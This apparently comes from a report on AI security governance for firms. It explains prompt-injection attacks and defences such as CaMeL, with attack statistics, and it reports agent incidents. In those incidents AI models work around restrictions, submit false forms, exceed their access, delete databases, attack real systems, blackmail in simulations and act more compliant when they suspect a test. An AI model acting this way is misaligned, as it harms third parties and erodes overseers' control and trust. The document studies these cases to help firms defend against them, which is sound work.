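Some risk remains even when all controls are working, and this is called residual risk. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, tells developers and operators to recognise that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite their controls. It also requires developers to tell the firms that run their systems about any security threats they cannot resolve. A firm can ask its supplier for a list of these threats, and a supplier that claims to have none has probably not looked hard enough.

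David C writes that the firm then has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. If it can't, he says, the task may not suit a language model. This conclusion is unusual in a vulnerability programme, where the firm normally expects to keep the system and repair it.

### What a 99% filter leaves

A filter examines text before the model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

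| Share of attempts the filter stops | At least one of 30 gets through | At least one of 300 | At least one of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 99.9% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If a filter lets through a tenth as many attacks, the attacker only has to try ten times as often, and a program can send 3,000 emails as easily as 300.

Real attempts are not independent. If 300 candidates copy the same hidden sentence from a website, the filter will probably catch either all of them or none. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the table shows. However, the model may ignore an instruction that gets past the filter. If it ignores 95% of them, and the two defences fail independently, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts falls from 95% to 14%. Filters are therefore worth having. But the two defences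 may not fail independently, because the filter is often a language model too and the same wording may work on both.

The best evidence on repeated attempts comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, 300 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

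Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the participants did not run out of ideas or find a wording that always worked. That fits the simple arithmetic fairly well, although the totals combine easy and hard scenarios, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced them.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But in 34 of the 41 scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The user would have had no reason to complain, so a firm can't rely on its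 staff to notice such attacks.

The models in that competition date from 2025, and several of the companies that made them helped run it. Gray Swan has repeated the competition since, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also started a bug bounty, which pays people who find successful attacks on agents as companies deploy them. A firm should ask when its supplier last tested the model it now uses, because a good result for an older model is weak evidence that a newer one is secure.

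Screening training data has a similar weakness. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass screening and still make a model misbehave.

### Limits outside the model

Security engineers have a better approach than filtering. They assume that the attack will sometimes succeed and limit what it can achieve. David C recommends putting safeguards in ordinary software, which applies the same rule however persuasive a message is. A customer may talk the refund agent into approving a refund, but the software check that would prevent the agent's mistakes on sale items would also stop this payment.

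He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier can send the firm an invoice but can't read its ledger, so the invoice assistant shouldn't be able to read the ledger while it is reading the supplier's email. The assistant could copy out the invoice number and amount, and ordinary software could then look them up in the ledger and draft the payment. This extends least privilege by making the assistant's access depend on whose text it is reading as well as on its task.

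The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the rule's author acknowledging that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Much of an agent's appeal is that it can read a message and act on it straight away.

Some tasks lose little usefulness when the model is restricted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs for screening CVs. The obvious design gives one model all the CVs together, so a hidden sentence in one CV can promote its author or disparage everyone else. A safer design uses a separate model call for each CV, which may return only fixed items such as years of experience or a score. Ordinary software then ranks the candidates. A dishonest candidate can still raise their own score, as they could by lying on the CV,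 but can't affect how the model scores anyone else.

The safer design also limits what the recruiter can get. It can rank candidates but can't write a free-form comparison of the best five, because a model would have to read their CVs together and the hidden sentences could influence it again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having one model write a template before anyone opens a CV, with blanks that other models fill in from one CV each. This comparison is safer but more rigid, and the entries can still be false.

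A firm can also set a limit outside the model by asking a person to approve each sensitive action. This works only if the person reads what they are approving, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known general design is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It extends the parameterised query to a whole task by fixing the command before the data arrives.

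Suppose a clerk tells an assistant, "Find the amount on Harlow's latest invoice and email it to Priya."

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the latest email from Harlow, extracts the amount and emails it to Priya.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches Harlow's email.
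3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and extracts the amount. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter stores the amount with a tag recording where it came from and who may see it. The planning model never reads it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the email, it checks the tags against the firm's rules. One rule might be that data from the ledger can go only to people who are allowed to read the ledger.

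If Harlow's email contains a hidden instruction to send the ledger to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow it. But the model has no way to send anything, and the program has no step for sending the ledger. The instruction can at most change the answer, so Priya may receive the wrong amount. CaMeL therefore doesn't replace the clerk who compares an invoice with past payments.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the design in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to several specialised agents. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL. The team ran 949 attack cases against each of five models, with no protection, with CaMeL on every agent, and with an extended version of CaMeL described below. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

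| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made the biggest difference to two older models. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. Its low figure probably doesn't show that it was able to recognise the attacks.

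No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 949 cases, even without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a firm still shouldn't buy the newest model and skip the redesign, because the attacks came from a fixed set and a determined person would adapt. Even with no successes in 949 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, and at that rate 300 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The same uncertainty applies to CaMeL's zeros, but an engineer also has a reason to expect zero from its design, because text from outside can't add a step to the plan. The only evidence for GPT-5.5 is its record so far.

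### What CaMeL costs, and where it fails

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks, it cut the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from planning before seeing the data. If Harlow's email says that the amount is in a separate spreadsheet, an ordinary agent opens the spreadsheet, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already covered that possibility.

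CaMeL also requires developers to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than lightweight filters, partly because it writes long programs. Other defences have similar drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that 33 needed extra computation and that most could not support tasks in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads along the way.

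The protection can also disappear when agents work together. In one test where every agent ran CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent correctly received the summary as untrusted data, but then put it in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent trusted its instructions, so it followed a request hidden in the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

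The extended version closes this gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately, which reduces task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average. It still relies on CaMeL's interpreter, which can fail to track some indirect influences of untrusted data. Another follow-up, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds a check of the whole plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL applies its rules only just before each tool is used.

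Two agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system, and an assessor who scores them one at a time would miss the problem. An assessor who is told that every agent is secure should therefore ask how text passes between them.

### Telling a managed risk from a purchased filter

Prompt injection counts against the sufficiency claim, because an attack can succeed while every existing control works as designed. It also supports the part of the false-confidence argument about habits of mind. A team that is good at closing vulnerabilities may treat this one as closed, and David C has met many professionals who misunderstand prompt injection, though he gives no figures. But it doesn't support taking the problem away from the security department, because the best defences are permissions, separation and checks in ordinary software, which security engineers already know how to build.

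To find out whether a firm manages the risk or has only bought a filter, assessors can ask the owner of one AI system what the worst outcome would be if a hidden instruction got past every filter and the model obeyed it. At a firm that manages the risk, the owner of an invoice assistant might answer that it could draft a false payment, but only to a bank account already on file, and that a clerk would have to release the payment. At a firm that has only bought a filter, the owner is more likely to answer that the filter would have caught the instruction.

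The assessor can then check the first answer without attacking the model. In a test copy of the system, an engineer replaces the model's output with requests an attacker would want, such as a payment to a new account, and records which ones go through. Those requests would also go through in a real attack that fooled the model. ETSI recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system. Here, they need to understand the payment system as well as language models.

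A supplier that advertises a filter as 99% effective should be able to say who wrote the test attacks, whether the testers could see the filter's responses and try again, and how many honest messages it blocked. David C advises particular caution about products that block known phrases, because attackers can reword a request in endless ways, and about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

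The risk register should list prompt injection as an open risk for each system that reads text from outsiders, with the name of the person who accepted the risk and a date for reviewing that decision. It is a good sign if the firm can name a use of AI that it turned down or cut back because the remaining risk was too high.

An attacker usually needs several tries, so blocked messages and failed tool requests in the firm's logs may be the first sign that someone is practising an attack. If the filter blocked 299 of one sender's 300 messages last month, a firm that manages the risk will have investigated the sender and checked what happened when the remaining message got through.

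## When an AI agent does harm and nobody attacked it

AI agents can also do harm through unintended autonomy, which means taking actions their operator did not want, with no outside attacker involved. Sometimes the agent has misread an unclear request. At other times it acts against its operator's known wishes, which is adversarial behaviour in the second sense. For example, it may carry on after the operator tells it to stop.

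### Why the logs look normal

Suppose a wholesaler's agent has to email a sales report by noon every Monday. One Monday the sales database rejects its request because of maintenance. An employee would probably warn the manager that the report will be late, but the agent still has an administrator account from an earlier job, so it restarts the database, gets the figures and sends the report at 11:50. The restart destroys the delivery records that warehouse staff were entering at the time.

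The security log shows a valid administrator account connecting from its usual server and restarting a database. An analyst looking for intruders would have no reason to investigate further. The only problem is that nobody wanted the restart, and security logs rarely include the information needed to tell whether an action was wanted.

An ambiguous request can have the same result. If a manager tells the agent to "clear out old customer records", the agent has to decide what counts as old and whether to archive the records or delete them. Whichever it chooses, the log will show a permitted action.

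Training may partly explain why agents press on. Developers often reward a model for completing tasks, so a workaround that completes the task can earn a reward unless someone notices it.

### What Claude did on real websites

The fullest account of such behaviour from an AI company is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It describes four kinds of action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and the paid data to a state agency. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the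 websites, and Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House.

Anthropic does not name the organisations involved in most of the cases. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that one was the US State Department, which received 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August after practice websites failed to load.

The best-documented case involves a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank.

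Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records had marked the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. That delay is closer to three months than to the two often described.

Claude had permission to use the web and the form was open to the public, so it didn't have to bypass any safeguards to send the tip. The request to carry out example tasks didn't make clear whether Claude was allowed to submit a real form.

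Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it reported earlier in the year. That may be right, but the impact in Philadelphia was small partly because another organization's spam filter caught the tip. If murder investigators had read it, they might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Nobody outside the company can work out how often this happened because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of test runs affected.

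Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's published tests. At a firm whose agents produce 50,000 responses a day, that rate could still mean almost five attempts a day. The firm's own rate could be higher or lower, because its tasks and restrictions differ from those in the tests.

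Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches this behaviour. The software blocked every case in the October report, but that is weaker evidence that it would catch cases nobody has found yet. The company is also changing its training and still reviewing lower-risk transcripts and its own everyday use of Claude.

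### Test agents that reached other companies' systems

The more severe incidents came to light in July. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected test runs, four of which involved the same organisation. In the tests, Claude models were told to attack a simulated network built by an outside partner, Irregular. They were also told that they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

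In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. SecurityWeek reports that 15 outside parties installed it and that the model used it to enter a real security vendor's systems.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe. It also commissioned an independent investigation from METR, which evaluates AI models.

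In July, according to The Decoder, Anthropic classified the incidents as infrastructure and operational errors, on the grounds that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it was also calling the models' actions misaligned. Researchers had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the network was real, and the model still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

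More reassuringly, the models kept to their assigned exercise, never tried to hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such harm is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed Mythos 5 internet access when it asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

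These incidents also raise a question for the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act exempts research and testing that a company does before releasing a model, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the Act applies to a simulated test that reached real systems by accident.

### What the laboratory cases prove

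A director could reasonably conclude that if Anthropic and OpenAI can't control their agents, no ordinary firm can. A CISO could reasonably reply that ordinary firms don't remove an AI model's safeguards and then tell it to attack a network.

AI companies have unusual expertise and large security teams, but the misconfigured tests went unnoticed for months. This is good evidence that skilled people can miss this kind of failure. We can learn little from it about maturity scores, because none of these accounts includes one for either company.

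The published numbers can't be applied to an ordinary firm either. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected, or 0.004%, while AISI found nine out of 43, or 21%. Much of the difference arises because Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, whereas AISI had switched internet access on. AISI also counted runs with any action outside the test's scope, while Anthropic counted only those that compromised real systems.

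The cases are more useful for testing the claim that mature security is sufficient. Anthropic's July incidents don't refute it, because a basic security control had failed. McKerchar, writing for Sophos, sees the OpenAI escape as a containment problem and thinks 30-year-old cybersecurity fundamentals still decide the outcome. Sophos sells security products, but the open connection supports his view.

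The false police tip is better evidence that mature cybersecurity governance is not enough to prepare a firm for AI risk. Claude sent false information to a murder inquiry even though no connection had been left open by mistake and no password had been stolen. A firm with excellent access controls could still have an agent that does the same.

Anthropic could find the tip months later because it had kept a transcript, which is another reason for firms to keep their agents' records.

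### Two databases deleted at ordinary firms

This kind of harm can also happen outside hacking tests and AI laboratories. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin said the agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did restore it. An agent's account of the damage is therefore a poor guide to whether data can be recovered.

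PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working on a test version when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a key created for another purpose. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and the backups stored with it.

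Like the wholesaler's agent, Crane's had a task, met an obstacle and used access available to it. A key limited to its original purpose would have stopped the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

### Handling an agent like an insider

Security teams already deal with insiders who misuse legitimate access, such as a salesperson who copies the customer list before joining a competitor or a careless administrator who deletes the wrong folder. Firms limit the damage by giving staff narrow access, requiring approval for irreversible actions, and monitoring activity. The argument from security is that firms can handle agents the same way.

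The table tests these controls on four cases.

| Case | Narrow access | Approval for irreversible steps | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude sends a false tip to the police | Works if the agent can open only practice pages | Works if someone must approve every form | Works only if it blocks the form before Claude sends it |
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | Works if the key can't delete storage | Works | Too slow if a person has to react |
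| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Works if the test has no internet connection | Works if the reviewer realises that the package is real | Works only if it blocks the package before release |
| Claude reaches paid data without paying | Works only if the agent can't open the site | Probably fails, because reading data seems harmless | May reveal it afterwards |

At least one familiar control would probably have prevented each of the four cases, which strongly supports the security reply. Narrow access is the most dependable of these controls because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a problem.

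Confining an agent to practice pages reduces its usefulness more than any other control, because the agent can't book a flight or check a supplier's prices. Many firms will therefore want to allow more access and rely on approval and monitoring, which depend more heavily on the agent resembling a human insider.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of a firm's protection against insiders depends on detecting or influencing their motives. It checks references, watches for copied files after a resignation, and relies on most people's fear of losing their jobs. None of this would have helped in Philadelphia, where Claude had no grudge against the police and nothing to gain. To monitor an agent, a firm has to compare each action with the assigned task. If someone has asked the agent for a sales report, a database restart should raise an alert even when the agent's account has permission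 to do it.

Models sometimes act against the people in charge, though most of the evidence comes from invented situations. Anthropic defines agentic misalignment as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4, when facing replacement in simulated offices, resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

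An AI agent's disobedience isn't always something a firm should fear. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports a scenario in which a fictional chief executive told Claude to drop a warning about a failed safety test. Claude kept raising it and helped an employee blow the whistle. That would alarm some directors and relieve others. Researchers built these scenarios to provoke a conflict, so they show what a model can do, but not how often it will do it in a firm's everyday work.

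Pressure may affect what an agent does even when the agent has no recognisable motive. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run small simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose, sometimes in favour of harmful ones. Auditors already look for fraud where staff have impossible sales targets, and they could reasonably examine agents' targets too.

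A more practical problem is that an agent can do harm faster than a person can respond. A security analyst who reads an alert within ten minutes is doing well, but PocketOS's data was gone in nine seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that the company now runs during its tests. When the check detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

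Having a person approve every action isn't a workable substitute. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes two minutes, the firm needs about 67 hours of staff time a day. If only 1% of the actions are irreversible and the firm requires approval only for those, it needs 40 minutes a day. This works only if the firm correctly identifies which actions are irreversible. A restart, for example, can look reversible if the firm overlooks its effect on warehouse staff.

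Another difficulty is that a firm can run hundreds of copies of one agent. An employee's bad decision usually affects only their own work, but copies given the same task may all make the same bad decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company's website in four separate runs.

Using copies of the same agent also weakens the rule that one person drafts a payment and another releases it. If an agent gets 4% of drafts wrong and an independent checker misses one error in ten, 0.4% of drafts go through with an error. If the checker is a copy of the agent and misreads the same invoices, the figure could approach 4%. A firm that uses AI to check AI should find out which model does each job and test the checker on the drafter's real mistakes.

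Yet copies of an agent do not always behave the same way. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 stayed within scope in 34 of the 43 runs. An assessor who watched five of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stay within scope when it does the same job thousands of times.

An AI agent can also behave differently in testing than in use. Employees may likewise behave well on probation, but their managers get to know them over the years. Upstox, citing an Anthropic report, says that Claude Opus 4.6 considered whether it was being tested and became somewhat more compliant when it suspected it was. In internal pilots, the same model had sent emails without authorisation while trying to complete its tasks.

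In the hacking incidents, by contrast, the models did real damage partly because they thought they were in a test with fictional targets. BTW Media notes that Opus 4.7 continued after recognising signs that its target was real, while a newer internal model eventually stopped. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent behaves best during a test, or that it will take more care once the work is real.

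One partial answer is to test the agent on live work without letting it act. For a month, the wholesaler's agent could read the real sales data and propose each step, while software recorded the proposals and a person carried out the good ones. If the agent proposed restarting the database, the firm would find out without losing any deliveries. Once the agent has permission to act, the firm should keep recording the agent's blocked and unusual requests and compare them with the trial month. An increase would suggest that the work has changed or that the trial missed something.

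The firm should repeat the trial whenever the supplier changes the model. Unlike an employee, an agent can start behaving very differently overnight while its account, permissions and name in the access records stay the same.

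## Do firms with mature security have fewer AI incidents?

After checking a firm's controls one by one, an assessor may still want to know how much weight to give the overall maturity score. That depends on whether firms with more mature security have fewer AI incidents. The best survey on this suggests that they have fewer security incidents involving AI, but it doesn't cover failures without an attack, such as wrong refunds or biased hiring scores.

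### What Kroll found

Kroll (2026) reports that 89% of companies with very low cyber maturity had suffered at least one security incident involving AI applications or models in the previous two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. The share across all companies surveyed was 76%. Kroll, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity and AI governance services, paid the research company Sapio to survey 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers in November and December 2025. They worked in 10 countries, 450 of them in the United States, at companies with annual revenues from $50 million to more than $5 billion.

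Among the most mature companies, 54% reported an AI incident, compared with 89% of the least mature. That is a gap of 35 percentage points, and it means the most mature companies were 39% less likely to report an incident. The difference looks more impressive when measured by companies that reported no incident, because the 46% among the most mature is about four times the 11% among the least mature. A director could be shown either comparison, but in both, more than half of the most mature companies still reported an incident.

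In an earlier release, Kroll (2026) reported that only 10% of companies reached very high maturity, so the 54% comes from about 100 companies. If those companies were a random sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 44% to 64%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the bottom group had only 30 companies, the gap would be between about 20 and 50 points, again assuming random sampling.

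Few boards have to choose between the top and bottom of the scale, so it is more useful to compare the top tier with all other companies. If the top 10% had a rate of 54% and the overall rate was 76%, the other 90% must have averaged about 78%. Learning that one of these companies was in the top tier should have lowered a director's estimate of its chance of an AI incident from 76% to 54%, which is a useful difference but still leaves an incident more likely than not.

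Kroll's survey was taken at one moment, so it can't establish Kroll's conclusion that "robust security foundations directly translate to AI security resilience". The mature companies may have had fewer incidents because they governed their AI better, which a company with average security could also do. Of the most mature companies, 69% had a centralised AI platform strategy with security controls, compared with 39% of the least mature. The mature companies were also six times as likely to spend more than a fifth of their AI budget on testing security controls. Kroll could test this explanation by comparing mature companies with and without a central platform.

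Kroll's releases and its page for the full report, *Bridging the Cyber Resiliency Gap* (2026), define neither maturity nor an AI incident. TechSpective's *The Gap Between Buying Security and Actually Having It* (2026) refers to what "the research classifies as very high cyber maturity", which suggests that Kroll graded the companies from their answers instead of asking them to grade themselves. Anyone who plans to rely on the 54% should ask Kroll for the questionnaire and its definition of an incident, because a client list pasted into a chatbot and a hijacked AI agent could both count as one.

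The cost figures need more caution. Kroll reports that AI-related security incidents cost 27% of organisations more than $1 million. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, only about one in 20 medium and large businesses put the cost of their most disruptive breach or attack above £10,000. The difference is very large, though both figures could be right, because the UK survey includes much smaller businesses and its figure covers a single breach.

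Kroll also says that cyber incidents cost more mature organisations 50% less per dollar of revenue. That figure covers all cyber incidents, not only those involving AI. Dividing by revenue also makes the same loss look smaller at a larger firm. A $200,000 incident costs 0.2% of revenue at a $100 million company but 0.1% at a $200 million company.

### A survey that points the other way

The security company Proofpoint surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries for a 2026 report. Half of the organisations with AI security controls had experienced an AI incident, according to CIO Influence's *Proofpoint Research Reveals Half of Global Organizations Experienced AI Incidents*, although the article's title applies that figure to all organisations. Among all organisations, 42% had a confirmed or suspected AI incident.

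These figures also imply that organisations with AI security controls were almost twice as likely to have had an incident as those without. Half of the 63% with controls had one, which accounts for 31.5 of the 42 percentage points. The remaining 10.5 points come from the 37% without controls, so about 28% of that group had an incident.

Controls probably don't cause incidents. A firm that uses a lot of AI has more that can go wrong and more reason to buy controls. Some firms buy them because of a recent incident, and the controls may then reveal others that would have gone unnoticed. Proofpoint also asked about AI security products, which a firm can buy in a week, while Kroll asked about mature security programmes, which take longer to build. The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other, and Kroll's more directly tests whether mature security predicts fewer AI incidents.

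Confidence can mislead in the same way. The identity security company RSA sponsored a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders at organisations with at least 2,500 employees. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 49% of those who were extremely confident they could find every AI agent had reported an agent-related incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests that firms may have invested after an incident and now feel surer, or that they may be more confident than their control over agents justifies. A third possibility is that leaders who can find their agents also detect more of the incidents those agents cause.

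### Surveys that measure something else

Consultants and vendors sometimes cite *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance and Google Cloud, as evidence that maturity helps. The study is based on an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025. It compares organisations by how complete their AI governance policies were, not by how mature their cybersecurity was, so an organisation with weak security and a thorough AI policy would be in the top group.

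The outcomes are different too, as these figures from the release and from Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025) show.

| Outcome | Comprehensive AI policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adoption of AI agents | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Has tested AI for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |
| Trains staff on AI tools | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Confident in protecting AI systems | 48% | 23% | 16% |

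None of these outcomes is a count of incidents. Training staff probably helps prevent incidents, but adopting AI agents early gives a firm more chances to have one. The study also doesn't measure cybersecurity maturity, so it doesn't test whether mature firms have fewer AI incidents. Google paid for the study and helped write the questionnaire, though the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

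The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 840 executives and cybersecurity leaders in March 2026, all at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. EY (2026) calls the better performers "Secure Creators" and selects them partly for having few cybersecurity incidents. They would therefore have fewer incidents by definition, so the comparison can't test whether good security prevents incidents.

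EY's study is more useful for showing how unevenly a security programme can cover a firm. Respondents rated how well their security teams could see and protect 475 types of asset, such as cloud storage and factory equipment. On average, 36% of assets fell below average on both measures, compared with 47% of AI systems and tools.

In August 2026, Digital Journal published *AI risk is not just a technology problem* (Sandle, 2026), under a headline saying that new research showed "why leadership matters more than controls". That research is almost certainly *CISO Perspectives on AI Risk*, a study with the same message that the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search had released two days earlier (IANS, 2026).

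*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. Those with low AI security maturity rated their current AI risk at 7.8 out of 10 on average, while those with more mature programmes rated it at 3.7. Of the CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 80% said senior leaders had a fair or good understanding of it, compared with 48% of the pessimists. Clear ownership of AI governance was also associated with optimism (74% against 40%).

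Despite its title, IANS's *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026) measured how much risk CISOs perceived, rather than how much their firms faced. CISOs whose AI programmes worked well would rate their risk as low, but so would CISOs with false confidence in weak programmes. Both the foundation argument and the false-confidence argument would therefore predict the survey's result.

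### Which way the weaknesses push Kroll's result

That leaves Kroll's 35-point gap as the main direct evidence. It is better evidence than IBM's breach figures, which leave out firms that had no breach, but it has several weaknesses that could mean it overstates or understates the real difference.

People are poor judges of their own firm's maturity. For *The State of Cyber Defense 2023*, Kroll graded more than 1,000 organisations on their ability to detect and respond to attacks, using their answers about tools and practices. In the least mature group, 43% considered themselves very mature, compared with 13% of the most mature group. If Kroll had relied on self-ratings, many weak firms would have entered the top tier and raised its incident rate, making maturity look less useful than it is.

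Grading firms from their answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Adam Malone, who runs Kroll's incident response business, told TechSpective that 30% to 40% of CrowdStrike customers had not configured the company's security product as recommended. A security chief at one of those firms could truthfully say that the firm has the product without knowing that it isn't working properly.

A more serious problem is that the same person reported both the firm's maturity and its incidents. A CISO who has just spent a month on a leak may describe every part of the programme more harshly, while one who has had a quiet year may take that as proof that it works. This would make maturity look more useful than it is, and could produce a gap even if maturity had no effect.

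Timing could have the opposite effect. Kroll asked about incidents over two years, and a firm could have had an incident and then improved its security in that time. If Kroll graded security at the end of that period, the firm would count as a mature firm with an incident, even though its security was poor when the incident happened.

Mature firms may also notice more of their incidents. Rosanes (2026), in *Why a clean incident history is a poor proxy for cyber readiness*, warns that a clean record may reflect the quality of a firm's monitoring more than its safety. A firm that keeps no record of what its agents do may not notice that one has been hijacked, and so can't report it. Such gaps make maturity look less useful than it is, but only slightly in Kroll's survey. The least mature firms there already reported an incident rate of 89%, so unnoticed incidents could add at most 11 points.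 In Proofpoint's survey, about 28% of organisations without controls reported an incident, so unnoticed incidents could completely change the result.

A mature firm may also define "incident" more narrowly. If an employee pastes one customer's address into a chatbot, a firm with a written threshold may log a minor event, while a firm without one may report it as an AI incident. This difference would make maturity look more useful than it is.

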